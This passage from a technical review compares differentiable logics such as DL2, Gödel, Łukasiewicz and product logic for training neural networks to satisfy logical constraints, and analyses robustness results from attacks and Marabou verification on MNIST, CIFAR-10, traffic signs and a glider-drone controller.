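The squared form applies the Reichenbach formula to the squares of the two truth values, then takes the square root. It had the highest product of the two percentages on both class-similarity tasks. On traffic signs DL2 had the highest product, 68.1%, but the lowest-scoring logic, Gödel, was only 2.5 points behind. In the table by Flinkow and colleagues, constraint satisfaction fell below the baseline only for the Kleene–Dienes and Yager implications on Fashion-MNIST, although they wrote that training with any logic significantly improved it.

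The paper is subtitled "A Research Preview", and its main caveat is the weight λ on the logical loss. Flinkow and colleagues trained each network with a range of weights up to 10 and kept the weight with the best combined result, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 for DL2 and 10 for Goguen. They warned that a poor choice could make the Gödel implication, which should do badly in theory, beat those that should do best. They also suspected that a poor λ explained DL2's small gain on CIFAR-10, 3.6 points against 24.3 for Kleene–Dienes, although both logics rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B". At the workshop, they showed that the effect of λ was not monotonic, so results at one weight are a poor guide to results at the next.

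### Counterexamples and balanced weights

Flinkow and colleagues changed both of these features in their 2025 study. They used Auto-PGD to search the ε-ball around each training image for violations, because the dataset itself might contain too few, and they replaced the search over fixed weights with GradNorm. They trained small convolutional networks for 50 epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The study includes one experiment with a verifier, but most of its evidence comes from attacks.

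Chen and colleagues introduced GradNorm in 2018 for networks that learn several tasks at once. It treats the weights on the losses as quantities to learn alongside the network:

1. Measure the size of the gradient that each weighted loss sends back into the network, and take the average.
2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training. The loss with the larger remaining share is learning more slowly.
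3. Give each loss a target gradient size, equal to the average size × (its remaining share ÷ the average remaining share)^α.
4. Move the weights so that the gradient sizes approach their targets, and rescale the weights so that their sum stays the same.

Suppose the prediction loss has fallen to 30% of its starting value and the logical loss to 60%, and their gradients have sizes 2.0 and 1.0. The average remaining share is 45% and the average gradient size is 1.5. The target gradient sizes depend on α, which the researcher still has to choose. With α = 1, the targets are 1.0 for the prediction loss and 2.0 for the logical loss, so GradNorm shifts weight toward the logical loss. With α = 0, both targets are 1.5, however far each loss has fallen.

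GradNorm removes much of the advantage that a logic could gain from the scale of its loss. But it sets only one weight for the whole logical loss, so it cannot change how a logic divides its gradient among images or between the premise and the conclusion of an implication. It also cannot create a gradient where the loss is flat, so the results still reflect all of these differences.

For each logic, Flinkow and colleagues report results from the point in the last 10% of training where the product of prediction accuracy and constraint security was highest. They measured both on the test set, so this selection slightly inflates every score. The tables give one result per logic, with no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of a percentage point or two are weak evidence.

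### One comparison: standard robustness

Standard robustness requires that no class probability change by more than δ anywhere in the ball. Unlike classification robustness, it does not depend on the true label, so a network can satisfy it around an input it misclassifies. It is a single comparison, so all the fuzzy logics give the same loss and share one column.

| Dataset and measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy |
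|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1), prediction accuracy | 99.17% | 92.97% | 91.02% |
| MNIST, constraint accuracy | 79.41% | 99.44% | 100.00% |
| MNIST, constraint security | 0.02% | 80.82% | 93.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1), prediction accuracy | 89.79% | 79.22% | 75.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST, constraint accuracy | 55.81% | 99.66% | 99.55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, constraint security | 0.02% | 58.14% | 86.89% |

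Random sampling can miss violations that an attack finds. In the baseline column for MNIST, about four in five random samples satisfied the property, yet the attack found a violation for almost every image.

The fuzzy comparison gave much higher security than DL2's, at a cost of 2 points of prediction accuracy on MNIST and 4 on Fashion-MNIST. The shapes of the two losses suggest why. Let d be the largest change in any class probability. When d is above 0.1, the losses and their slopes are:

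- DL2: loss d − 0.1, slope 1
- Fuzzy: loss (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1), slope 0.2/(d + 0.1)²

The fuzzy slope is 5 just above the threshold, 1 at a change of about 0.35, and 0.2 at a change of 0.9. An image that narrowly fails therefore gets 25 times the weight of one that fails badly, whereas DL2 weights both equally. Constraint security depends only on how many images pass, not on how badly the others fail, so a loss that gives more weight to near misses suits this score. Both losses increase with d, so the same point in the ball is worst for both. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the training updates than from the attack.

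Flinkow (2024), in *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning with Logical Constraints in Practice*, reported the same ranking on traffic signs from an earlier version of the experiments. With δ at 0.01, the fuzzy comparison reached 68.76% satisfaction and DL2 reached 56.46%. Here the fuzzy network also had higher prediction accuracy.

### "And" with "or": groups of traffic signs

The 2025 traffic-sign constraint divides the signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs. The total probability of each group must be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98 throughout a ball of radius ε = 16/255. If a network that meets this constraint misreads a 100 km/h sign, it should confuse it with another speed limit, not a stop sign.

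| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.66% | 63.61% |
| DL2 | 98.27% | 88.61% |
| Gödel | 98.32% | 93.58% |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05% | 94.21% |
| Product | 98.27% | 92.77% |
| Yager | 98.23% | 93.08% |

Every logic improved security by at least 25 points and lost less than one point of accuracy. The four fuzzy logics were within 1.5 points of each other on security, and DL2 was 4 points below the lowest of them. Flinkow and colleagues had chosen this constraint to compare the logics' "and" and "or", and had expected shadow-lifting to help, but the two shadow-lifting logics here, DL2 and product, had the two lowest security scores. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan had already called their results "somewhat surprising" after an earlier run at a larger ε, in which Gödel logic came first.

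The "or" may also explain DL2's position. For a group with total probability p between the two thresholds, DL2 multiplies the two violations, which gives a loss of (p − 0.02)(0.98 − p). Its slope is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5, where the network is least decided. The fuzzy comparison rule treats the two alternatives unequally because it measures violations relative to the size of the numbers. At p = 0.5, "p ≤ 0.02" has truth value 0.08 and "p ≥ 0.98" has 0.68. All four fuzzy logics then push p upward, with slopes of about 0.75 to 0.9 (taking Yager's parameter as 2). DL2's "and" has strong gradients everywhere, but here they depend on the gradients of the "or", which can vanish.

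Łukasiewicz logic's narrow lead is also doubtful, because its "or" can be fully true when both alternatives are false. If a group has a total probability of 0.95, the two alternatives have truth values of 0.041 and 0.984. These add up to more than 1, so the loss is zero even though the group violates the constraint. The same happens for every total from about 0.90 up to 0.98. The study defines its attack as a search for the highest logical loss. If the tests used each network's own logic to compute that loss, the attack on the Łukasiewicz network had no gradient in this range and could have missed some violations.

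### "If … then": even and odd digits

Flinkow and colleagues used two further constraints to compare implications. They trained the networks on the data alone for 10 epochs before adding the logical loss, so that the networks could already classify reasonably well.

The even/odd constraint on MNIST is meant to teach a network that a 7 resembles other odd digits more than even ones. For a picture of a 7, it consists of two implications:

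- If the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, that total must be at least three times the odd total.
- If the odd digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, the odd digits other than 7 must have at least three times the even total.

For a picture of an even digit, the roles are reversed. In a balanced dataset, each premise should be false about half the time, which makes its implication vacuously true. The last two columns show how often this happened.

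| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security | "Even" premise false | "Odd" premise false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.43% | 25.18% | 62.75% | 55.54% |
| DL2 | 91.50% | 72.39% | 16.97% | 90.52% |
| Gödel | 91.66% | 89.47% | 94.45% | 94.96% |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 90.41% | 77.59% | 52.34% | 55.10% |
| Łukasiewicz | 90.83% | 99.93% | 0% | 100% |
| Product, Reichenbach | 91.10% | 99.94% | 0% | 100% |
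| Product, steepened Reichenbach | 90.97% | 99.72% | 0% | 100% |
| Product, Goguen | 91.00% | 48.27% | 70.45% | 59.58% |
| Yager | 90.70% | 99.57% | 0% | 100% |

Four logics exceed 99.5% security, with almost no change in accuracy. But the percentages imply that their networks satisfy the constraint by giving the even digits a total probability of at least 0.6 for every picture, including pictures of odd digits. Suppose a network shown a 7 gives the label 7 a probability of 0.20 and each of the five even digits 0.16. The even total is 0.80, more than three times 0.20, so the first implication holds. The second holds vacuously. The label 7 still has the highest single probability, so the network classifies the picture correctly. Yet it rates the digit as four times as likely to be even as odd, which is the opposite of what the constraint was meant to teach.

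Flinkow and colleagues describe the opposite shortcut, in which the odd total is always above the threshold. That does not fit their percentages, but a network that took this shortcut would be no better.

The network trained with Gödel logic made both premises false about 95% of the time by keeping both totals below 0.6. The Gödel implication never pushes a premise down, but its loss can be large even when the premise is false. For a picture of a 4 with an even total of 0.9 and an odd total of 0.1, the premise "odd total at least 0.6" has truth value 0.29 and its conclusion has 0.07. The Gödel implication here takes the value of the conclusion, so the loss is 0.93 even though the implication is true. Training can reduce this loss by moving probability from the even digits to the odd ones, which probably draws the two totals together.

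Only the Kleene–Dienes network kept both premises false about half the time, as expected for this task, and its security was 77.59%. The highest security scores therefore cannot be used to tell which networks learned the relation between the digits.

### Class similarity and the collapse in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, vacuous satisfaction did much more damage. The constraint has ten implications, one for each class, such as "if the cat probability is at least 0.1, the dog probability is at least the frog probability". The radius was 24/255. The last column shows prediction accuracy times constraint security, which the study used to select its results.

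| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security | Accuracy × security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83% | 64.96% | 36.96% | 23.2% |
| DL2 | 65.54% | 78.23% | 61.69% | 40.4% |
| Gödel | 58.94% | 65.08% | 86.08% | 50.7% |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 13.93% | 99.38% | 21.79% | 3.0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66% | 99.97% | 97.07% | 18.1% |
| Product, Reichenbach | 13.06% | 99.93% | 13.25% | 1.7% |
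| Product, steepened Reichenbach | 16.05% | 99.21% | 9.54% | 1.5% |
| Product, Goguen | 52.50% | 97.65% | 79.65% | 41.8% |
| Yager | 16.59% | 99.47% | 24.60% | 4.1% |

Łukasiewicz logic has the highest security, but its network classifies fewer than one picture in five correctly, compared with one in ten for guessing. Flinkow and colleagues attribute such low accuracy to vacuous satisfaction. The network satisfies the rule by lowering the cat probability, even for pictures of cats, because it then no longer has to rank dog above frog. Other researchers have called this tendency shortcut satisfaction or implication bias.

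The gradients show where this pressure arises. Let c, d and f be the probabilities of cat, dog and frog. Under the fuzzy comparison rule, the truth values are:

- premise: x = 1 if c is at least 0.1, otherwise 2c/(c + 0.1)
- conclusion: y = 1 if d is at least f, otherwise 2d/(d + f)

If the cat probability is 0.6, the premise is fully true and its slope is zero. The implication's value then depends only on the conclusion, so training raises dog relative to frog, as intended. The threshold gives the premise a fuzzy truth value only when the cat probability is below 0.1, where the premise is already false. Flinkow and colleagues wrote that it would always do so, and would therefore reveal the differences between the implications.

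At a point in the ball where c and d are both 0.05 and f is 0.45, the implication is true because its premise is false. However, the fuzzy premise still has a value of 0.67, and the conclusion has a value of 0.2. The next table gives each logic's push on these two values and its network's prediction accuracy.

| Logic | Push down on the premise | Push up on the conclusion | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
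| DL2 | 0 | 0 | 65.54% |
| Gödel | 0 | 1 | 58.94% |
| Product, Goguen | 0.45 | 1.5 | 52.50% |
| Yager | 0.55 | 1.1 | 16.59% |
| Product, Reichenbach | 0.8 | 0.67 | 13.06% |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | 18.66% |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 1 | 0 | 13.93% |
| Product, steepened Reichenbach | 1.8 | 1.5 | 16.05% |

The comparison rule then strengthens the push on the premise. At c = 0.05, the premise's truth value changes 8.9 times as fast as c, while the conclusion's changes 3.6 times as fast as d. Under the Reichenbach implication, the loss is therefore about three times as sensitive to the cat probability as to the dog probability. If the picture does show a cat, the logical loss opposes the prediction loss, which pushes c up.

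The three networks that kept an accuracy above 50% came from the logics with the smallest push on the premise. This fits the paper's explanation, although the match is not exact, because Yager and Goguen change places when the conclusion is closer to being true. DL2 gives no push below the threshold, since its loss is 0 whenever the statement is true. Above the threshold it can push the cat probability down, but often only weakly. With c = 0.6, d = 0.1 and f = 0.2, its loss is 0.5 × 0.1, so the gradient for closing the gap between dog and frog is five times the gradient for lowering cat.

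A network can make nine of the ten premises false, but not all ten, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 must include one of at least 0.1. A network that answered "0.95 deer, 0.05 horse" for every picture would satisfy the whole constraint, since the deer implication requires only that horse score at least as high as truck. It would have 100% security and 10% accuracy, which is close to the Łukasiewicz network's scores.

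The Kleene–Dienes, Yager and both Reichenbach networks satisfied the constraint on more than 99% of random samples, but they lost most of their accuracy and were less secure against attacks than the baseline network, which was trained without any constraint. They are a large exception to the study's general finding that a logical loss improves security and slightly reduces accuracy.

An earlier version of this experiment, with ε at 0.6, had a very different outcome. Flinkow reported that DL2 reduced accuracy the most, from 59.50% to 30.13%, while the network trained with Łukasiewicz logic kept 54.34% accuracy and satisfied the constraint for 97.38% of images. The later study used a smaller radius and replaced ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD, among other changes. Both versions used the same implication formulas, so the gradients of those formulas alone do not determine which logic leads to the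 shortcut.

### The row marked as best

The study marks Goguen as the best result for class similarity, but Gödel scores highest on the study's stated measure, prediction accuracy multiplied by constraint security. Gödel scores 50.7%, Goguen 41.8% and DL2 40.4%.

The second oddity in the Gödel row is that its security (86.08%) is 21 points higher than its constraint accuracy (65.08%). An attack should find at least as many violations as random sampling does, and security is not higher than constraint accuracy for any other network in the study's tables. The two Gödel values may be in the wrong columns, which would explain both oddities. Swapping them lowers the Gödel product to 38.4% and makes Goguen the best row, as marked.

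The attack could also have produced the unusual Gödel result, because Gödel logic can assign a large loss to a true implication. An attack that maximises this loss may settle on a point that satisfies the constraint and miss a real violation nearby. For example, c = 0.05, d = 0 and f = 0.5 gives the maximum loss of 1, although the implication is true. A real violation with c = 0.2, d = 0.10 and f = 0.11 gives a loss of only 0.05. The other fuzzy implications can mislead an attack in similar ways, but DL2 cannot, because its loss is positive only for real violations. If each network was attacked using the loss of its own logic, this problem matters for every security score on an implication. However, a misled attack would not explain why Goguen is marked, so a transposition seems more likely.

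### Do strong gradients explain the results?

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong derivatives matter more than shadow-lifting, the two kinds of inference behind implications, or consistency. The data support their doubts about these other properties better than their claim about strong derivatives.

The evidence against shadow-lifting comes from the traffic-sign groups, where the two shadow-lifting logics came last. But that experiment changed "or" along with "and", and for DL2 it also changed the comparison rule. In the 2023 trial, which used the same "or" for all the fuzzy logics, DL2 came first and product logic second when scored by accuracy multiplied by satisfaction. The differences were small in both trials. Shadow-lifting clearly did not dominate the outcome, but neither trial isolates its effect.

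Consistency predicts little about security. Across the seven fuzzy configurations, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.4 for even and odd digits, which is weak evidence with so few cases, and about zero for class similarity. The Reichenbach implication, the only one that closely follows both kinds of inference, had the highest security in the digit task and nearly the lowest in the class-similarity task.

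The claim about strong derivatives is harder to test because the study describes their strength in words but does not measure it during training. It describes the derivatives of DL2's "and" as strong everywhere, yet DL2 had the lowest security of any logic on standard robustness and traffic signs, and the second lowest on the digits. It calls the product "and" unsuitable for learning, yet product logic with the Reichenbach implication did best on the digit task. On CIFAR-10, a strong gradient on the premise coincided with the collapse in accuracy.

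These results fit a narrower explanation, that where the gradient acts matters more than its overall strength. The fuzzy comparison has its largest gradient on near misses, DL2's "or" has zero gradient midway between its alternatives, and several implications still apply a gradient to a premise that is already false. Testing this explanation would require changing one of these features at a time while keeping the rest of the logic fixed, which the 2025 study did not do. The study concluded that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to name one logic for arbitrary constraints, datasets and networks, and recommended studying which kinds of constraint need which gradient properties.

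## 2025: the first comparison scored by a verifier

Attack scores depend on the attack as well as the network, so Flinkow and colleagues scored one additional experiment with the verifier Marabou. They trained three small convolutional networks on MNIST: a baseline, one with DL2 and one with fuzzy logic. The property was strong classification robustness with ε = 0.4 and δ = 3.0, so the true-class logit had to be at least 3.0 everywhere in the ε-ball. Marabou then had 30 seconds per image to prove or refute the property for 500 test images, at five values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4.

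### What the tools could check

Standard robustness would have been the obvious property to verify, because the attack scores for DL2 and fuzzy logic had differed most clearly on it, but Flinkow and colleagues could not verify it with their tools. The property compares the network's outputs for the original image and a changed one, so it involves two runs of the network. Marabou itself can handle several runs. Wu and colleagues describe a search for infinite loops in a robot's behaviour that used one query with a linked copy of the control network for every time step. The original image is also fixed, so the network's output for it is a constant that could be computed in advance.

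Softmax is a more basic obstacle because it is built from exponentials, and Marabou's complete procedure covers only linear and piecewise-linear functions. Marabou 2.0 can also approximate some smooth functions and refine the approximation where it is too loose, but Wu and colleagues list only sigmoid and tanh for this mode. Vehicle supported only Marabou, although some other verifiers accept softmax, including PyRAT, which came third in the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

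Algebra does not turn the softmax threshold into a linear condition either when there are ten classes. With two classes, a probability of at least 0.52 means that the true logit leads the other by at least 0.08, which is linear. With ten, it means that the nine values of e^(wrong logit − true logit) add up to at most 0.92, and the exponentials make this condition nonlinear. A stricter linear condition would have been enough, because the probability is at least 0.52 whenever the true logit leads each of the other nine by 2.28. But that takes nine comparisons per image, whereas a threshold on the raw logit takes one.

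The less demanding property has the loophole mentioned earlier, that a network can meet it by raising every logit. This could easily happen in training, because an output layer normally has an adjustable constant for each class, and training could raise all ten until the true logit stays above 3.0 throughout the ball. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so nothing in the training objective opposes this except weight decay, which gently shrinks a network's parameters.

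An extreme case shows how much this property differs from robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it cannot be robust around images of all ten digits. But if all ten logits for the grey picture were 5, it would meet the threshold for every digit. Flinkow and colleagues suggest also requiring the other nine logits to stay below the threshold, which would raise the number of queries per image from 1 to 10.

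### The results as published

The table gives the percentages that Flinkow and colleagues reported. The brackets show the number of images proved and the number for which Marabou reached an answer. Prediction accuracy was 96.50% for the baseline, 93.07% for DL2 and 94.87% for fuzzy logic.

| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified at ε = 0.1 | 49.87% (195/391) | 99.80% (495/496) | 99.80% (498/499) |
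| Verified at ε = 0.2 | 0.68% (3/444) | 92.98% (384/413) | 92.70% (368/397) |
| Verified at ε = 0.3 | 0% (0/500) | 55.29% (183/331) | 52.16% (157/301) |
| Verified at ε = 0.35 | 0% (0/500) | 33.91% (117/345) | 27.18% (84/309) |
| Verified at ε = 0.4 | 0% (0/500) | 20.51% (73/356) | 9.22% (27/293) |
| Constraint security at ε = 0.4 | 79.68% | 100% | 100% |

DL2 and fuzzy logic are level at the two smallest radii. DL2 does better at the larger radii, and at ε = 0.4, the value used in training, its percentage is more than twice that of fuzzy logic.

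These percentages exclude every image on which Marabou timed out. That is harmless at ε = 0.1, where DL2 had four timeouts and fuzzy logic had one, but at ε = 0.4 DL2 had 144 and fuzzy logic had 207. Excluding them amounts to assuming that the undecided images would split between proofs and violations in the same proportion as the decided ones. There is no particular reason to expect this, since the undecided images are the ones Marabou found hardest.

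### Counting all 500 images

The next table includes the timeouts again, so each result is a range. The lower end counts only the proofs, and the upper end assumes that the property also holds for every image that timed out.

| ε | DL2: proved / refuted / timed out | DL2: possible share | Fuzzy: proved / refuted / timed out | Fuzzy: possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 99.0–99.8% | 498 / 1 / 1 | 99.6–99.8% |
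| 0.2 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 76.8–94.2% | 368 / 29 / 103 | 73.6–94.2% |
| 0.3 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 36.6–70.4% | 157 / 144 / 199 | 31.4–71.2% |
| 0.35 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 23.4–54.4% | 84 / 225 / 191 | 16.8–55.0% |
| 0.4 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 14.6–43.4% | 27 / 266 / 207 | 5.4–46.8% |

The ranges overlap at every radius, so the experiment does not settle which logic is ahead. At ε = 0.4, DL2 has 46 more proofs than fuzzy logic but also 17 more refutations, so which one ranks higher depends on whether the networks are compared by proofs or by known violations.

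The largest difference is in the timeouts. Marabou reached an answer for 356 images with the DL2 network and only 293 with the fuzzy one. DL2 may have produced a network that satisfies the property more often, or one that is easier to analyse in 30 seconds. If the same share of the undecided images satisfies the property for both networks, that share would have to be above 73% for fuzzy logic to overtake DL2. DL2 is therefore more likely to be ahead, but not by enough to call it the winner.

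More computing time could narrow the ranges. If Marabou checked one image at a time, the 1,425 timeouts took about 12 of the experiment's 19 hours. Kaulen and colleagues give 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each as an example of what the competition's rules allow. At 3.6 minutes each, retrying the 351 images still undecided at ε = 0.4 would take at most about 21 hours, though some would probably time out again.

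The experiment also has only one network per logic, which a longer run would not fix. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained five DL2 networks on MNIST for the same kind of property, and the share of images proved at ε = 0.1 had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The gap between DL2 and fuzzy logic in this experiment is 9 points when all 500 images are counted, so a different random start could plausibly have closed or reversed it.

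The advantage over the baseline is much more certain. At ε = 0.2, the baseline satisfies the property for at most 11.8% of the images, even if the property holds in every case that timed out, while Marabou proved it for at least 73.6% on each of the other two networks. From ε = 0.3 upward, Marabou refuted the property for all 500 images on the baseline.

This advantage shows that training with a logical loss helps a network reach the stated threshold, but it is weaker evidence that the network's labels became more stable. The baseline was not trained to put its logits above 3.0, and adding a constant to all ten would improve its verified share without changing any label.

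### Perfect security, but few proofs

At ε = 0.4 the attack found no violation for either the DL2 or the fuzzy network, but Marabou found violations for more than half of the 500 images, 283 with the DL2 network and 266 with the fuzzy one. Timeouts cannot explain this difference, because Marabou gives a counterexample for each violation it reports. The baseline's constraint security of 79.68% was just as misleading, since Marabou found a violation for every image it checked.

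Flinkow and colleagues name poor attack settings as one possible cause. They add that training against an attack gives no formal guarantee. The attack measures the loss at one point in the ball, and the loss elsewhere may be higher. They propose certified training as a next step. It computes an upper limit on the loss over the whole ball and reduces that limit.

A more specific cause may be that the DL2 and fuzzy losses are both flat wherever the property holds, so an attack makes progress only from a starting point that already violates it. Both networks also had a constraint accuracy of 100%, meaning that every random sample in the test satisfied the property. When random samples contain no violations, a security score of 100% is almost guaranteed.

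The same problem would affect training. If the attack finds no violation for an image, the logical loss for that image is zero and only the prediction loss changes the network. This may be why neither network fully exploited the loophole in the property. Raising all the logits further would have removed the remaining violations with almost no downside, but violations that the attack misses give training no signal to do so. The 2026 study tested the same kind of property with losses that still have a nonzero slope where the property holds, and Marabou then proved it for far more images.

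Flinkow and colleagues concluded on their 2025 conference poster that this kind of training gives some formal guarantees but not strong ones. That is consistent with the drop from over 99% at ε = 0.1 to 14.6% and 5.4% of all images at ε = 0.4.

### Why there is only one fuzzy result

Strong classification robustness is a single comparison, "3.0 ≤ true-class logit", with no connectives. Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logic therefore give the same loss and gradient at every point, as they do for standard robustness. Training with any of the four from the same random start would produce the same network.

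A fuzzy logic could treat "for every input in the ball" as a very long conjunction, which would use a t-norm, but here the attack handles it by searching for the worst point. The experiment therefore compares only DL2's rule for comparisons with the fuzzy one, and provides no evidence about the four t-norms. It also cannot test shadow-lifting, which is a property of "and", or the inferences behind implication.

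The difference between the two rules may still have influenced the result. Let z be the true-class logit at the point the attack returns. When z is below 3, DL2's loss is 3 − z, and its slope always has size 1. The fuzzy rule divides the violation by the combined size of the two numbers, which gives:

- for z between 0 and 3: loss (3 − z)/(3 + z), with a slope of size 6/(3 + z)²
- for z below 0: loss 1, with no slope

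The fuzzy slope is about 0.17 just below the threshold and rises to 0.67 as z approaches 0, so an image that narrowly fails gets about a quarter of the weight of one whose logit is near 0. In standard robustness, the same rule gave images that narrowly failed the most weight, because the network's output had to stay below the threshold instead of above it. GradNorm cannot correct this difference.

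This could help explain why fuzzy logic did better than DL2 on standard robustness but had fewer proofs here. However, if the fuzzy rule had left many more near misses uncorrected, we might expect its network to have more refutations than DL2's, and it had slightly fewer. With 207 images undecided, the explanation may be right or wrong.

### A first test with connectives

In principle, a property with connectives can reveal differences between the fuzzy logics. Later in 2025, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tried one in a poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, using networks that recognise which faces of a die are visible in a photograph. The property is that a network must not predict two opposite faces together. The poster lists Gödel logic and product logic in separate rows. The networks were small enough for Marabou to check on all 69 test images, with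 ε = 16/255.

| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security | Proved / decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0 / 66 |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 37.7% | 0 / 49 |
| Gödel | 91.3% | 7.3% | 0 / 65 |
| Product, Reichenbach | 92.8% | 7.3% | 0 / 65 |
| New smooth logic | 91.3% | 100% | 66 / 66 |

Marabou did not prove the property for any image on the networks trained with DL2, Gödel or product logic. The two fuzzy networks were slightly less secure than the baseline, but the difference was only one image out of 69. Of the three existing logics, DL2 had the highest security and the most undecided images. With 20 images undecided, the DL2 network could satisfy the property for up to 29% of the images, compared with at most 6% for either fuzzy network.

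The last row is for a logic that Flinkow and colleagues were developing, which replaces minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. With that network, Marabou proved the property for every image it decided. The result suggests that the choice of logic can greatly affect verification, but it does not rank Gödel and product logic, which tied at zero.

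## 2025: properties of the ACAS Xu kind

Safety properties of controllers can cover a wide range of situations and allow several safe responses, whereas robustness properties of image classifiers concern small regions around individual pictures and usually allow only one correct label. The standard examples of such safety properties come from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network has five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of an encounter between two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

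### Boxes of sensor readings

The ACAS Xu property φ2 applies when the other aircraft (the intruder) is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles can take any permitted value. These limits define a box, or hyper-rectangle, with a lower and an upper bound for each input. An ε-ball is a special case in which all sides are equal and the centre is a data point.

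The box for φ2 does not depend on any data point, so a single proof covers every encounter inside it. This also makes the score coarser, because the verifier returns one verdict per network and property instead of the share of several hundred images that it verified. According to Ladner and colleagues, four of the benchmark's ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 verdicts.

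Flinkow and colleagues designed their 2025 training framework for regions of this kind. It turns the conditions on the inputs into a box, and a modified PGD attack searches the box for the point with the largest logical loss. The differentiable logic translates only the requirement on the outputs. This rules out the vacuous satisfaction that ruined accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the premise was about the network's own outputs and training could make it false. Here the premise is about inputs the controller cannot change, such as the distance to the intruder.

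The paper uses φ2 as an example but prints the limit on the intruder's speed, 60 feet per second, as a lower bound instead of an upper bound. The printed box therefore contains the wrong encounters.

### Four safe answers in five logics

"When the intruder is dangerously close, do not advise clear of conflict" leaves four safe advisories. Because the lowest score wins, the property holds (ignoring ties) if at least one of the other scores is no higher than the score for "clear of conflict":

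weak left ≤ clear, or weak right ≤ clear, or strong left ≤ clear, or strong right ≤ clear

The property is violated only if "clear of conflict" scores lower than all four alternatives, so Marabou can search for a violation in a single query.

Training is harder because the logics translate "or" very differently. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.5, so an alternative that scores 0.6 misses by 0.1 and one that scores 2.5 misses by 2. Each cell of the table gives the loss, then the push on each alternative, which is how fast the loss falls as that alternative's score falls. In the last column, the first push is on the alternative that scores 0.6 and the second is on each of the others.

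| Logic | All four at 0.6 | All four at 2.5 | One at 0.6, three at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.0001; 0.001 | 16; 8 | 0.8; 8 and 0.4 |
| Gödel | 0.09; 0.83 on one only | 0.67; 0.11 on one only | 0.09; 0.83 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| Product | 0.00007; 0.0006 | 0.20; 0.03 | 0.03; 0.24 and 0.004 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0; 0 | 0.33; 0.06 | 0; 0 |

DL2 multiplies the four violations, so the gradient for each alternative is the product of the other three violations. This is 0.1³ = 0.001 in the first column and 2³ = 8 in the second, so the gradient is 8,000 times larger when all four alternatives miss by 2 than when they all miss by 0.1. GradNorm can scale up the whole logical loss, but it cannot change this ratio. This suits verification poorly, because a violation of 0.1 refutes the property as much as a violation of 2 does. Product logic has the same weakness when all four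 alternatives are close to being satisfied.

Gödel logic keeps a strong gradient when the property narrowly fails, and applies it only to the alternative closest to holding. This should help, because one safe advisory is enough and training need not disturb the scores of the other three. The drawback appears when the training data oppose the closest alternative. If "strong left" is closest but the data favour "strong right", the logical loss gives "strong right" no help until it becomes the closest. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of such one-sided gradients as fragile. The problem is milder than usual here, because the score for "clear of conflict" appears in all four comparisons, and Gödel logic raises that score, which brings every alternative closer to holding.

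The best gradient for training would be largest for the closest alternative, nonzero for the others, and would not fade near the boundary. None of the five logics has all three properties. Gödel logic gives the other alternatives no gradient, and the gradients of DL2 and product logic fade near the boundary.

Łukasiewicz logic fails in this example because its "or" again counts a set of false alternatives as fully true. If the alternatives have equal, positive scores, the loss stays at zero until those scores exceed seven times the score for "clear of conflict". For Yager logic with p = 2, the threshold is three times that score. A network could therefore advise "clear of conflict" at every point in the box without the loss correcting it.

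If "clear of conflict" has a negative score and the alternatives have positive ones, the fuzzy comparison rule is flat, so none of the fuzzy logics can correct the network, but DL2 can. Judging by the formulas, Gödel logic should therefore work better for near misses between positive scores, and DL2 for violations where the scores have opposite signs.

### A glider drone in place of ACAS Xu

Flinkow and colleagues could not test this on ACAS Xu because its training data are not public. They instead used a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. This also gave them more freedom in choosing properties. The drone should descend along the line y = −x. The controller is a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units that takes six measurements of the drone's motion and position. It outputs a number from 0.181 to 0.193 that sets the drone's centre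 of mass, whereas ACAS Xu chooses among advisories.

The study trained a separate network for each property and logic, using GradNorm and an attack with 50 iterations and 80 random restarts. It measured prediction error, constraint accuracy and constraint security, but did not run a verifier. The table gives constraint security, followed by prediction error in units of 0.0001.

| Property | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
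|---|---|---|---|
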